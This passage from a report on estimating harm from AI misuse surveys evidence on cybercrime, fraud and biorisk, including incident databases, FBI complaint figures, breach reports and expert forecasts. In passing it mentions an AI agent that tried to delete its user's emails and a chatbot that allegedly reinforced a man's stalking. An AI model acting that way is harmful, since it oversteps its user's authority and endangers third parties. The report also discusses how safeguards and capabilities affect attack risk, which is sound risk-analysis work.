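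The hardest problem is that one side relies on evidence of what people discuss and the other on evidence of what they use. Hughes and colleagues accept that successful users may keep quiet, but reply that if AI gave novices a real advantage, somebody would be selling tools or guides based on it, as happened with earlier criminal techniques. This is reasonable, but two of their own findings weaken it. Discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which they interpret as a sign that the method had started to work and no longer needed discussing. And when users asked for AI bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use mainstream companies' agents, so no criminal market developed. Silence and the lack of a market could therefore mean either that AI is of little use to novices or that ordinary commercial products already give them what they need.

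Both claims are probably correct within limits. By the middle of 2026 a novice with a good agent could break into some poorly defended companies, but most low-skilled offenders were not doing so or not making money from it. Anthropic's wording overstates its evidence if "sophisticated attacks" includes choosing valuable targets, turning access into money and avoiding arrest. The novice in the OALABS case left logs that revealed his identity and location in Addis Ababa, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*.

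An estimate of total harm depends heavily on which group gains. In the earlier invented example, the 1,900 novices had 38 successes and the 100 professionals had 465. If AI doubles the novices' success rate, it adds 38 successes. If it lets the professionals make 10% more attempts, it adds about 46. Novices would have to succeed about 13 times as often, or become 13 times as numerous, to add as many successes as the professionals would by doubling their attempts. That is conceivable if agents really do replace skill, which is disputed.

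### Data that could settle the dispute

Developers hold some of the data that would help most. Anthropic or OpenAI could draw a random sample of accounts used in attempted intrusions, including those that achieved nothing. Independent reviewers could then rate each person's skill from their instructions and compare the success rates of novices and experts for each generation of models. The gap should narrow as models improve if AI has replaced skill, and stay the same or widen if AI mainly multiplies it. Such a study would still miss attackers who use open-weight models.

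The Cambridge archive covers more than 15 years, so researchers could compare people who joined the forums in 2026 with those who joined in, say, 2018. They could measure how long each group took to go from asking basic questions to offering working tools or stolen access for sale. A much shorter interval for the 2026 group would be evidence that AI had lowered the barrier to cybercrime, although some sellers lie about what they have.

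Researchers could use computers that police seize from offenders to link prompts to a known person's education, earlier crimes and income, which forum posts and exposed logs don't reliably reveal. These computers would overrepresent people who are bad at avoiding arrest. But if AI has enabled people to hack who couldn't before, investigators should be finding more first-time offenders with no technical background behind serious intrusions, and the prompts on their machines would show how much of the work the model did.

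## Incident databases, crime statistics and single cases

Developers' records and criminal forums show misuse from the offender's side. Complaints to the police, breach investigations and news reports start from the harm, which makes them the best source for h, the harm per success. Their main weakness is that victims often can't tell whether the offender used AI.

### How incident collections gather and classify cases

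In TIME, Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced collection of media reports on harm involving AI. Its editors give each event a number and a title. Journalists or the people they quote usually decide that AI was involved, and the editors signal any doubt with words such as "purportedly" and "allegedly". Some incidents also get more detailed labels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes a scheme that separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. The database had applied this scheme to 214 incidents at the time. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a trial that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on this kind of sorting.

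*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026. Three groups, which together make up 43% of the total, consist mostly of misuse: scams and impersonation (27), political influence (25) and sexual imagery (12). Much of the rest is malfunction or carelessness, such as robotaxi crashes and invented citations in court filings. The groups don't match the definition of misuse exactly. The influence group includes two cases in which chatbots misjudged authentic war images, and the group for AI agents includes both a ransomware attack and an agent that tried to delete its user's emails.

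These counts depend heavily on where the editors looked. Fourteen of the 25 influence cases concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about the country's election and then worked backwards through the local press. By Atherton's numbering, the three previous quarterly batches contained 101, 108 and 109 incidents, and the latest was 36% larger than the one before. Without the 14 Kosovo influence cases and one Kosovo scam, the rise would have been 22%, and part of that came from older incidents the editors were catching up on. Atherton warns readers not to treat the clusters as measures of frequency.

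Incidents also vary widely in scale, yet each counts once. One of the 12 sexual-imagery cases concerns a student who reportedly posted a fake nude picture of a classmate, while another concerns a man who allegedly published hundreds of albums of deepfake pornography. The same limitation applies to the tally TechRound reports for 2025, in which deepfakes accounted for 179 of 346 incidents.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger collection that relies on automation. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then picks out the relevant events and categorises them by harm, severity, sector and country. The monitor lists about 19,660 incidents and hazards, where a hazard is an event that could have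 led to harm. These include accidents as well as misuse, such as a South Korean pupil's use of AI to cheat in school exams.

Automated grouping can also merge separate operations. One entry, the OECD's *Chinese Officials Use ChatGPT for Cross-Border Intimidation and Disinformation Campaigns* (2026), includes a news article about a whole OpenAI report on misuse. The entry's machine-written explanation mentions dating scams and fake law firms, which are missing from the title. Anyone who counted entries would record one case of state intimidation and miss the frauds.

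### The FBI's AI-related complaints

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the most detailed official figures. In 2025 the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the public reports online crime, received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) "AI Related", and these accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
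|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |

The victim largely determines whether a complaint is counted as involving AI. A complaint qualifies if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", and IC3 analysts review complaints only "as appropriate". This can make the figure too high. Some fraudsters sell fake investments in AI, as in the "Quantum AI" scheme in the AI Incident Database, and their victims would naturally mention AI even if the fraudsters hadn't used any.

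The figure can also be too low, because a victim may not notice that AI wrote the messages. The FBI says that losses of more than $8 billion from all investment fraud demonstrate that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap between the two figures would also appear if most of these frauds involved no AI. The FBI is probably right that victims miss a lot of AI use, but its data don't show how much.

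The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $39,900, nearly twice the overall average of $20,700. Most of the difference is because investment fraud, where losses are very large, made up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Within investment fraud the gap is much smaller ($145,100 against $118,500), and in romance fraud the average loss was lower in AI-related cases ($30,400 against $40,100). Even the gap in investment fraud may exist partly because people who lost more have more reason to study how the fraud worked, and so are more likely to mention AI.

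There is no trend to report yet because the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, as it notes in its three-year tables for victims aged 60 and over.

### Data breaches and European police

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. The American telecoms company collects the records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and police forces. Its figures on attackers' use of AI come instead from 793 accounts that Anthropic had acted against for malicious cyber activity. Anthropic says these figures are from the same study as its analysis of 832 banned accounts, so the two publications can't corroborate each other. Neither gives the share of breaches that involved AI.

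Verizon still compared the two kinds of data. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving access, made up 44% of the network entry methods that the banned users sought AI help with, but its share of actual breaches was 16%, the same as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising phishing's success rate against the organisations in its data. This is plausible, but a constant share is weak evidence for it. If AI had helped attackers equally with phishing and every other method, the number of breaches would have risen while phishing's share stayed the same.

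Most of the techniques were also familiar. In the median case, the attacker wanted help with a technique that 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools already used. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon concludes that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders knew how to detect, but warns that this conclusion might be out of date by publication. The breach data end in October 2025, more than five months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

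The most quoted number in Verizon's 2026 DBIR is the 31% of breaches that began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, which overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in. The figure does not measure AI use, but Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), said that this was happening "in an AI world". Three days later, the headline of ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) applied the 31% to AI-assisted attacks. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* made a similar mistake. An analyst who relied on either headline would wrongly treat the 31% as a measure of AI-assisted attacks.

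According to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), IBM found that attackers used AI in one in four breaches, 56% more than in 2025. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) also gives the 56% increase and names deepfake impersonation and AI-enabled malware as the main forms. A breached company may well recognise a fake video call, but it will find it much harder to tell whether a model helped write the malware. The one-in-four figure should therefore be treated as an informed impression until somebody checks it against attackers' own files. Security Management also gives the average cost of a breach as $6 million, but IBM puts the average at $4.99 million and uses the higher figure for one kind of attack on AI models.

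Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) counts more than 120 ransomware brands active in 2025, but its main conclusions about AI are general judgements without percentages. Europol's analysts think that AI lowers the barrier to entry, lets criminals work on a larger scale and makes deceptive messages more personal and convincing. They draw on wide experience of investigations, though Hughes and colleagues use forum data to dispute that AI lowers the barrier to entry. Europol also uses its assessment to argue that police need more AI tools and better access to data, so it has some interest in describing the threat as growing.

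### Chatbots before violent attacks

Several cases in the AI Incident Database concern people who consulted ChatGPT before an attack. In March 2025 a teenager allegedly asked it about ways to attack before trying to stab an officer at a police station in Tira, Israel. The perpetrator of a mass shooting at Florida State University in April allegedly used ChatGPT to help plan it. In May someone stabbed and injured three pupils at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, after reportedly using ChatGPT to plan the attack.

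AI's contribution to these attacks is uncertain, but the attackers probably needed little technical help. Stabbing someone takes no specialist knowledge, and people planned shootings long before chatbots existed. A search engine would probably have answered general questions about planning, although a chatbot can combine the answers and fit them to one person's situation. AI may therefore have only a slight effect on p, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

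A chatbot could matter more by affecting whether someone attempts violence. In one case in the database, ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a Pittsburgh man's stalking and threats against women. A search engine can lead a person to material that encourages violence, but a chatbot can also respond repeatedly to that person's grievances. If such conversations lead some angry people to become attackers, they increase N, the number of actors, which capability tests don't measure. The allegation doesn't establish that this happened, because the man might have made the same threats without ChatGPT.

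The database's descriptions of these cases do not show whether ChatGPT refused or gave a warning, or whether OpenAI flagged the account. Finding out would require the complete conversation, including refused and reworded requests, and OpenAI's moderation records. Extracts are a poor substitute because a prosecutor has reason to quote the answers that helped the attacker, and a developer has reason to quote the refusals.

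Finding a chatbot on an attacker's phone is weak evidence in itself that it contributed to the attack. If half of all young adults use chatbots, about half of young attackers will have a chat history even if chatbots have no effect on violence. Questions relevant to the attack are better evidence, but people planning an attack would once have typed many of them into a search engine.

### A fraud with a borrowed face

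The database also describes a fraud of nearly $1 million, dated July 2025, against an older person in Ontario. The fraudsters reportedly used a deepfake video of Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, to promote a cryptocurrency scheme.

Without the deepfake of the prime minister, the scammers could realistically have used a fake news article, a doctored photograph or a persuasive caller. Those are better comparisons than a search engine, which can't produce a convincing video. The video may have made the offer more believable, but it is only one part of a scheme like this. In the FBI's account of cryptocurrency investment fraud, criminals make contact through advertisements, social media or text messages, then move the victim to a messaging app. They show fake profits on a fake trading platform, offer loans to encourage larger payments, and charge invented taxes when the victim tries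 to withdraw money. Criminals take most of the money through these steps, which worked before deepfakes were common. Americans aged 60 and over who reported this kind of fraud in 2025 lost about $202,000 each on average, a figure that includes cases with and without AI.

The database's title for the case does not name an AI tool, so there is no developer to ask about refusals. If the fraudsters ran an open-weight model on their own computer, nobody could have refused or flagged the request. The best chance to stop the video may have come later, when a website or social network distributed it.

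### Three errors in reading the counts

An increase in press coverage can be mistaken for an increase in harm. Booth reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Editors were also becoming more interested in AI over that period, so some of the rise would have occurred even if harm had been constant. Coverage can also fall behind harm, because misuse such as calls with a cloned voice stops being news once it is common.

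The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* deals with part of this problem by tracking each theme's share of coverage, which removes the general growth in reporting. Some shares rose, some fell and others came and went. Shares can still mislead, because if stories about cyberattacks double while stories about synthetic media triple, the share about cyberattacks can fall.

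The number of users also changes. Suppose that reports of misuse double from 1,000 to 2,000 a year while the number of AI users triples from 10 million to 30 million. The rate falls by a third, from 100 reports per million users to about 67, but if the average report involves the same harm as before, total harm has doubled. A developer could truthfully say that misuse per user is falling while a police force needs twice as many investigators. The rate can also fall without offenders becoming less active, for example if nearly all the new users are office workers.

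The third error is to treat AI's presence as its effect. If L is the loss from crimes in which offenders used AI, and r is the ratio of that loss to what the same offenders would have taken without it, then

*loss due to AI = L × (1 − 1/r)*

The FBI's figure for AI-related investment losses is $632 million. Assuming AI was used in all of these frauds, it caused about $57 million of the loss if it made the fraudsters 10% more effective (r = 1.1), $316 million if it doubled their takings, and nothing if they would have stolen just as much without it. Researchers can't estimate r from the complaints, because nobody sees how the same fraud would have gone without AI. They need a comparison, such as an experiment that shows similar people either a deepfake or an ordinary fake advert.

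The missing cases may matter more than r. If half of the other $8 billion in investment losses also involved AI that nobody noticed, AI would have caused another $364 million of loss even if it raised the fraudsters' takings by only 10% (r = 1.1). That is more than it would have caused in the labelled cases if it had doubled the takings there. An estimate that uses only complaints labelled as involving AI can therefore overstate AI's effect in those cases and still understate its effect on investment fraud as a whole.

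### Realised harm and unexpected uses

Despite these problems, complaint data measure money that people actually lost, which no laboratory test can do. They can also correct mistaken impressions of how much different AI crimes take from victims. The call from a "relative in distress" with a cloned voice is among the best-known AI crimes, but victims reported losing just over $5 million to AI-related distress scams in 2025, less than 1% of what they reported losing to AI-related investment fraud. Some victims won't have realised that the voice was a clone, but the reported losses would have to be more than 100 times too low to match those from investment fraud.

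News-based collections are better at revealing uses that nobody had thought to test, which Goldstein and Sastry's framework can't assess. Tests concentrate on weapons, hacking and persuasion. In one incident that the AI Incident Database added between May and July, someone used a made-up picture of a "homeless man" in false reports of burglary and sexual battery in Florida. In South Korea, an apparently AI-made image misled the authorities searching for an escaped wolf.

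In two other Florida cases, scammers reportedly sent the owners of missing dogs AI-generated images of their pets and asked for money to pay a vet. The model only had to generate a picture of a dog, which no developer would treat as a dangerous capability. Now that the cases are on record, an analyst can define the scenario and start to estimate its scale, for example from the number of people who post pictures of lost pets with a phone number.

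## Risk models and expert forecasts

Each kind of evidence described so far informs only one or two terms of the basic decomposition, and the different kinds rarely cover the same actors, models and period. One way to estimate harm per year is to judge what the evidence implies for every term and then combine the judgements. The other is to ask experts for the final figure and let them weigh the evidence themselves.

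### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, published a detailed method for the first approach in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to hacking.

1. **Choose the scenarios.** The researchers combined types of actor, target and attack, which can give 560 combinations in hacking alone. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic, historically rare or nearly identical to others, and those where they expected AI to make little difference. Nine remained, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
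2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the four terms of the basic decomposition. The researchers split the chance of success into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network and moving between machines. They included a step only if failing it would stop the attack, so the chance of success is the product of the steps' probabilities, each conditional on success at the step before. Five steps at 80% each give 33%.
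3. **Estimate every factor without AI.** The researchers used historical statistics, case studies and security companies' reports, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist then reviewed each model. To test this review, they once falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a specialist, who objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** They used two sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and linked each factor to one of the two sets.
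5. **Estimate how AI changes each factor.** Experts judged what value a factor would take if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. This technique is called Monte Carlo simulation. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, so that someone who is pessimistic about every factor produces a pessimistic total.

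For the fifth step, the researchers used a form of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see one another's estimates and reasons, and then revise. They approached 43 security specialists, and nine took part. For each question, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. One scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each specialist had to give 50 such answers in each of two rounds.

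Because this takes weeks or months, the specialists covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. For the other eight, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 detailed descriptions of five security professionals and had it answer as each of them. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

### Results of the nine cyber models

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. This result is weak evidence about cybercrime in general, because the researchers had already excluded scenarios where they expected AI to matter little.

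Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall is a statistical artefact. The estimates without AI had long upper tails, which raise an average. The simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, so the average dropped even where they thought AI made almost no difference.

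No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the main one. The simulated experts argued that more attempts would raise the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure. Their argument now looks doubtful, because developers have since reported many cases in which agents made it worthwhile to attack more targets.

The models gave much higher and more uncertain totals for AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In the ransomware scenario, the average of the human specialists' results was above the range containing the middle half of them, so a small share of very high outcomes accounted for much of the expected harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. The "current" AI in their models is also more than a year old and predates Claude Mythos Preview.

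The models assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting around safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. Murray and colleagues propose an extra factor for this, the probability that an actor obtains unrestricted access. They left it out because determined actors could still get past the safeguards of leading models. If an analyst does include it, it should multiply only the harm that AI adds, since a criminal who can't use AI may carry on without it:

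*harm with safeguards = harm without AI + s × (harm with full access − harm without AI)*

where s is the probability of access.

### A worked example: impersonation fraud against small firms

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how much small firms in one country lose each year to criminals who pose as a supplier or director and persuade the firm to pay them. With AI, the criminals can clone the director's voice and write convincing messages in any language. All the numbers in this example are invented. The brackets show 90% ranges, which the analyst thinks have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

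| Factor | Without AI | AI multiplies it by | Evidence that informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups attempting the fraud | 400 (200–800) | 1.25 (1–1.56) | Police cases, forum studies, and developers' bans adjusted for the detection rate |
| Firms each group targets per year | 500 (250–1,000) | 2 (1–4) | Prompt logs and other files from attackers' machines |
| Chance that an employee believes the request | 2% (1–4%) | 1.5 (1–2.25) | Experiments that send staff fake requests made with and without AI |
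| Chance that the payment goes through and the firm never recovers it | 25% (20–31%) | 0.8 (0.64–1) | Bank and police records of blocked and recovered payments |
| Loss per successful fraud | $20,000 ($10,000–$40,000) | 1 (0.8–1.25) | Police complaints and insurance claims |

Without AI, the middle values give 200,000 attempts, 1,000 successes and a loss of $20 million. The AI multipliers combine to 3, which raises the loss to $60 million. The fourth multiplier is below 1 because the analyst expects banks and firms to tighten their checks in response.

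Each range runs from the middle value divided by some number k to the middle value multiplied by k. If the factors are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the range of their product has the same form, with

K = exp(√Σ(ln kᵢ)²)

Without AI, k is 2 for four factors and 1.25 for the fifth, so K is about 4.1 and the 90% range for the loss is $5 million to $81 million. The 90% range for the combined AI multiplier is 1.2 to 7.3, and the range for the loss with AI is $11 million to $320 million.

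Much of the uncertainty, such as how much a typical victim loses, is common to the estimates with and without AI, so their ranges can overlap a lot even when AI is likely to have an effect. The multiplier shows the effect of AI more clearly, and there is only about a 2% chance that it is below 1. The median estimate of the added loss is about $37 million a year, with a 90% range of about $3 million to $240 million.

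The expected (mean) added loss is about $71 million, almost twice the median, because the distribution has a long upper tail. An analyst who reports either figure should therefore state which it is. If safeguards kept AI from 40% of the fraudsters, and those fraudsters carried on as they had without it, the expected added loss would fall to about $43 million. A high-quality open-weight voice-cloning model would largely undo this reduction.

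About 60% of the uncertainty in the combined multiplier (measured as variance on the logarithmic scale) comes from the number of firms each group targets. Better data on that number would therefore improve the estimate more than another experiment on whether employees believe cloned voices.

The range depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. If they all rose and fell together, the range without AI would widen from $5–81 million to $1–400 million. The factors are probably linked to some extent, because a fraud that succeeds more often will attract more criminals.

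### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

There is no comparable record of biological attacks from which to calculate a rate, so forecasts of them depend much more on judgement. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities.

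| Condition | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row were a requirement that leading models stay closed and resist jailbreaks, and a legal duty on companies that make synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. If the experts are right, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, assuming that governments enact them and that they work.

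Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, the nonprofit that ran the study, reports in its summary that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. By the median expert's reasoning, that would put the annual risk for 2028 at about 1.5%.

The institute's next survey, which began in August 2025, showed no such jump. The institute asked 77 people about a slightly broader outcome, a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that people may overstate how much a hypothetical result would change their minds. They may expect the world to be much more dangerous once AI matches top virologists, then find that it looks much the same when that happens.

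This second survey, by Parry and colleagues, also asked participants to predict the results of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 27% of the beginners with AI would complete the core laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate group, with a median of 40%. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate forecasts, predicted 16%. The differences between the groups are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but they are a reason not to assume that experts in a field are good at forecasting it.

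After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI raised the completion rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%. But participants predicted that the completion rate with AI would be only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

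The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In Parry and colleagues' first round, a quarter of the participants put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second round, but participants had seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may simply have moved towards the group. The question also covered accidental releases from laboratories, so even an accurate forecast would overstate the probability of misuse.

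*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI, models only deliberate attacks, using separate components. Righetti assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make pathogens as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. This adds an expected 12,000 deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar medians, though all their forecasts were very uncertain.

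Under both approaches, therefore, such capabilities would raise the estimated annual risk from a few tenths of a percent to around 1%. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Righetti also worked on the 2025 survey. Ten years without such an epidemic wouldn't settle how large the risk is either, because the chance of that is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and still 86% if it is 1.5%.

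### Cyber forecasts from 2026

The closest equivalent in hacking is *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study of programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. It estimates that of the 2017 worms, WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. The study concludes that the main obstacle to such attacks is that few people have the skill to write code that can take over widely used software without any action by the user.

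Between July 2025 and January 2026, the researchers surveyed security specialists and superforecasters, with 17 to 21 people in each round. Participants considered a scenario in which an openly available AI model without safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write such code within three months. The median specialist put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the estimate without this advance. The median superforecaster put it at 15%, three times the estimate without the advance.

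Most participants thought that either keeping the model closed with safeguards or giving defenders four months of access before an open release would reduce this risk, but they disagreed widely about how much. They expected safeguards to work better against less skilled hackers than against experts, and several doubted that four months would be long enough to fix the flaws defenders found.

The median specialist expected the capability in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029, but these dates may also have been too late. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of known Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, but Mythos, previewed in April, did so 181 times. When Halstead and Righetti wrote, nobody had publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, so they didn't think AI had met their condition. But they found it difficult to rule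 out that an open model at that level would meet it, and they say the forecast dates now appear conservative. A forecast of risk "if AI can do X" may therefore apply to the present much sooner than the forecasters expected.

Some severe scenarios do not depend on any single skill that AI might supply. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026) estimates that an attack causing $100 billion of damage would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week. This would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any previous cyberattack on a power grid. The study found no single technical obstacle to such an attack, so a high score on one hacking test would change its estimated likelihood less than it would for worms.

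For ordinary cybercrime, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts in May and June 2026 to predict the losses that victims report to the FBI. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median forecasts if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and if it progresses rapidly. The last column of the table shows what losses would be if they kept growing at their average rate from 2022 to 2025, about 27% a year.

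| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Continued 2022–25 growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $86 billion |

By 2031 even the rapid-progress forecast is below the recent trend. The experts may have good reason to expect growth to slow, since losses rarely keep doubling every three years. But a future rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because reported losses of $70 billion in 2031 would match the rapid-progress forecast and still be below the recent trend. These forecasts are easier to check than those for epidemics, because the FBI publishes a figure for losses every year, while a year without an epidemic is weak evidence about how likely one was.

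In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, defined as one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. These estimates include accidents as well as misuse. Participants most often expected such an event to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and of these only cyberattacks necessarily involve someone who intends harm.

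Multiples such as "three times the risk" also mean little without a reliable starting figure. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* reports that existing estimates of global damage vary widely. An extra $10 billion a year would be a 10% increase if cybercrime now costs $100 billion, but only 1% if it costs $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, therefore describe how much uplift AI would need to provide to add $1 billion or $10 billion in damage.

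### Asking for the total instead of the parts

A model built from parts includes only what its designers put into it. Murray and colleagues, for example, hold defences constant and don't let the number of attackers depend on the chance of success. In reality, criminals copy a profitable attack, potential victims improve their defences after heavy losses, and the easiest targets run out. An expert asked to forecast next year's total can take all of this into account, so critics can reasonably argue that experts' direct forecasts would be more accurate.

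The main reply is that narrow questions are easier to answer and that a total doesn't show where the risk comes from. A defender who knows that most attacks fail at a particular step can decide whether to strengthen the defenses there. A model also helps locate disagreements. If two experts give totals of $1 billion and $10 billion, they may disagree about the facts, or they may be imagining different attacks.

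This defence has limits, some of which Murray and colleagues acknowledge. When a model splits a step too finely, it leaves out routes that an expert would have considered without being asked. Experts may also assume different methods for different steps, so that the combined estimate doesn't describe any real attack. Agreement on every narrow factor can also hide disagreement about whether the model includes the right factors.

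The worm study gives some evidence on direct questions because it estimated total risk in two ways. Halstead and Righetti used the specialists' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion worm to calculate an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year without the AI advance. When the specialists instead assigned probabilities to different levels of total damage, their median expected loss was about $15 billion. The superforecasters' figures were $990 million and $10 billion.

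The second question also covered smaller worms, but Halstead and Righetti expect the largest attacks to cause most of the damage, and they consider the higher figures implausible. Those figures are probably due partly to the difficulty of estimating very small probabilities, since few people have any basis for choosing 0.1% over 0.01%. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected yearly loss.

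Direct questions therefore don't avoid the problem of structure, since their wording can change the answer by a factor of six or ten. The relative effect of AI was more stable, with the AI advance multiplying the estimated risk by roughly two to five whichever direct question Halstead and Righetti used. It makes sense to use both approaches and investigate any large gap between their results, as Halstead and Righetti did.

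### Benchmarks and simulated experts

In SaferAI's risk models, the estimated increase in risk is largest for the phishing scenario, which is also where the skills tested differ most from those the crime requires. Phishing depends on deceiving people, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests. The simulated experts had to infer how persuasive an AI system would be from the hacking problems it could solve.

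Murray and colleagues agree that experiments with people would give better evidence. They chose benchmarks because they are cheap, work for every new model and let experts consider capabilities that no model has yet. These are good reasons to use benchmarks as one input, but they don't justify relying on two benchmarks for every factor. Murray and colleagues say future versions should combine several indicators.

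The five simulated experts are personas played by one language model, so they are not independent sources, and their agreement can make a result look more certain than it is. In the ransomware scenario, the only one with answers from both groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower, and some of the human experts' increases in total risk were more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

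The simulated experts also disagreed less than the human experts did, and their uncertainty didn't consistently grow as they considered more capable AI. They sometimes estimated a smaller increase in risk for a more capable system than for a less capable one. The ranges in the eight scenarios that rely on them are therefore probably too narrow, and the totals may be too low.

In SaferAI's tests, the simulated experts could judge the difficulty of Cybench tasks, responded sensibly when a scenario had stronger attackers or defenders, and gave similar answers when the researchers switched between two related benchmarks. These results show some consistency, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. The human experts weren't a perfect standard either. One gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, apparently having overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer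 for every level of capability.

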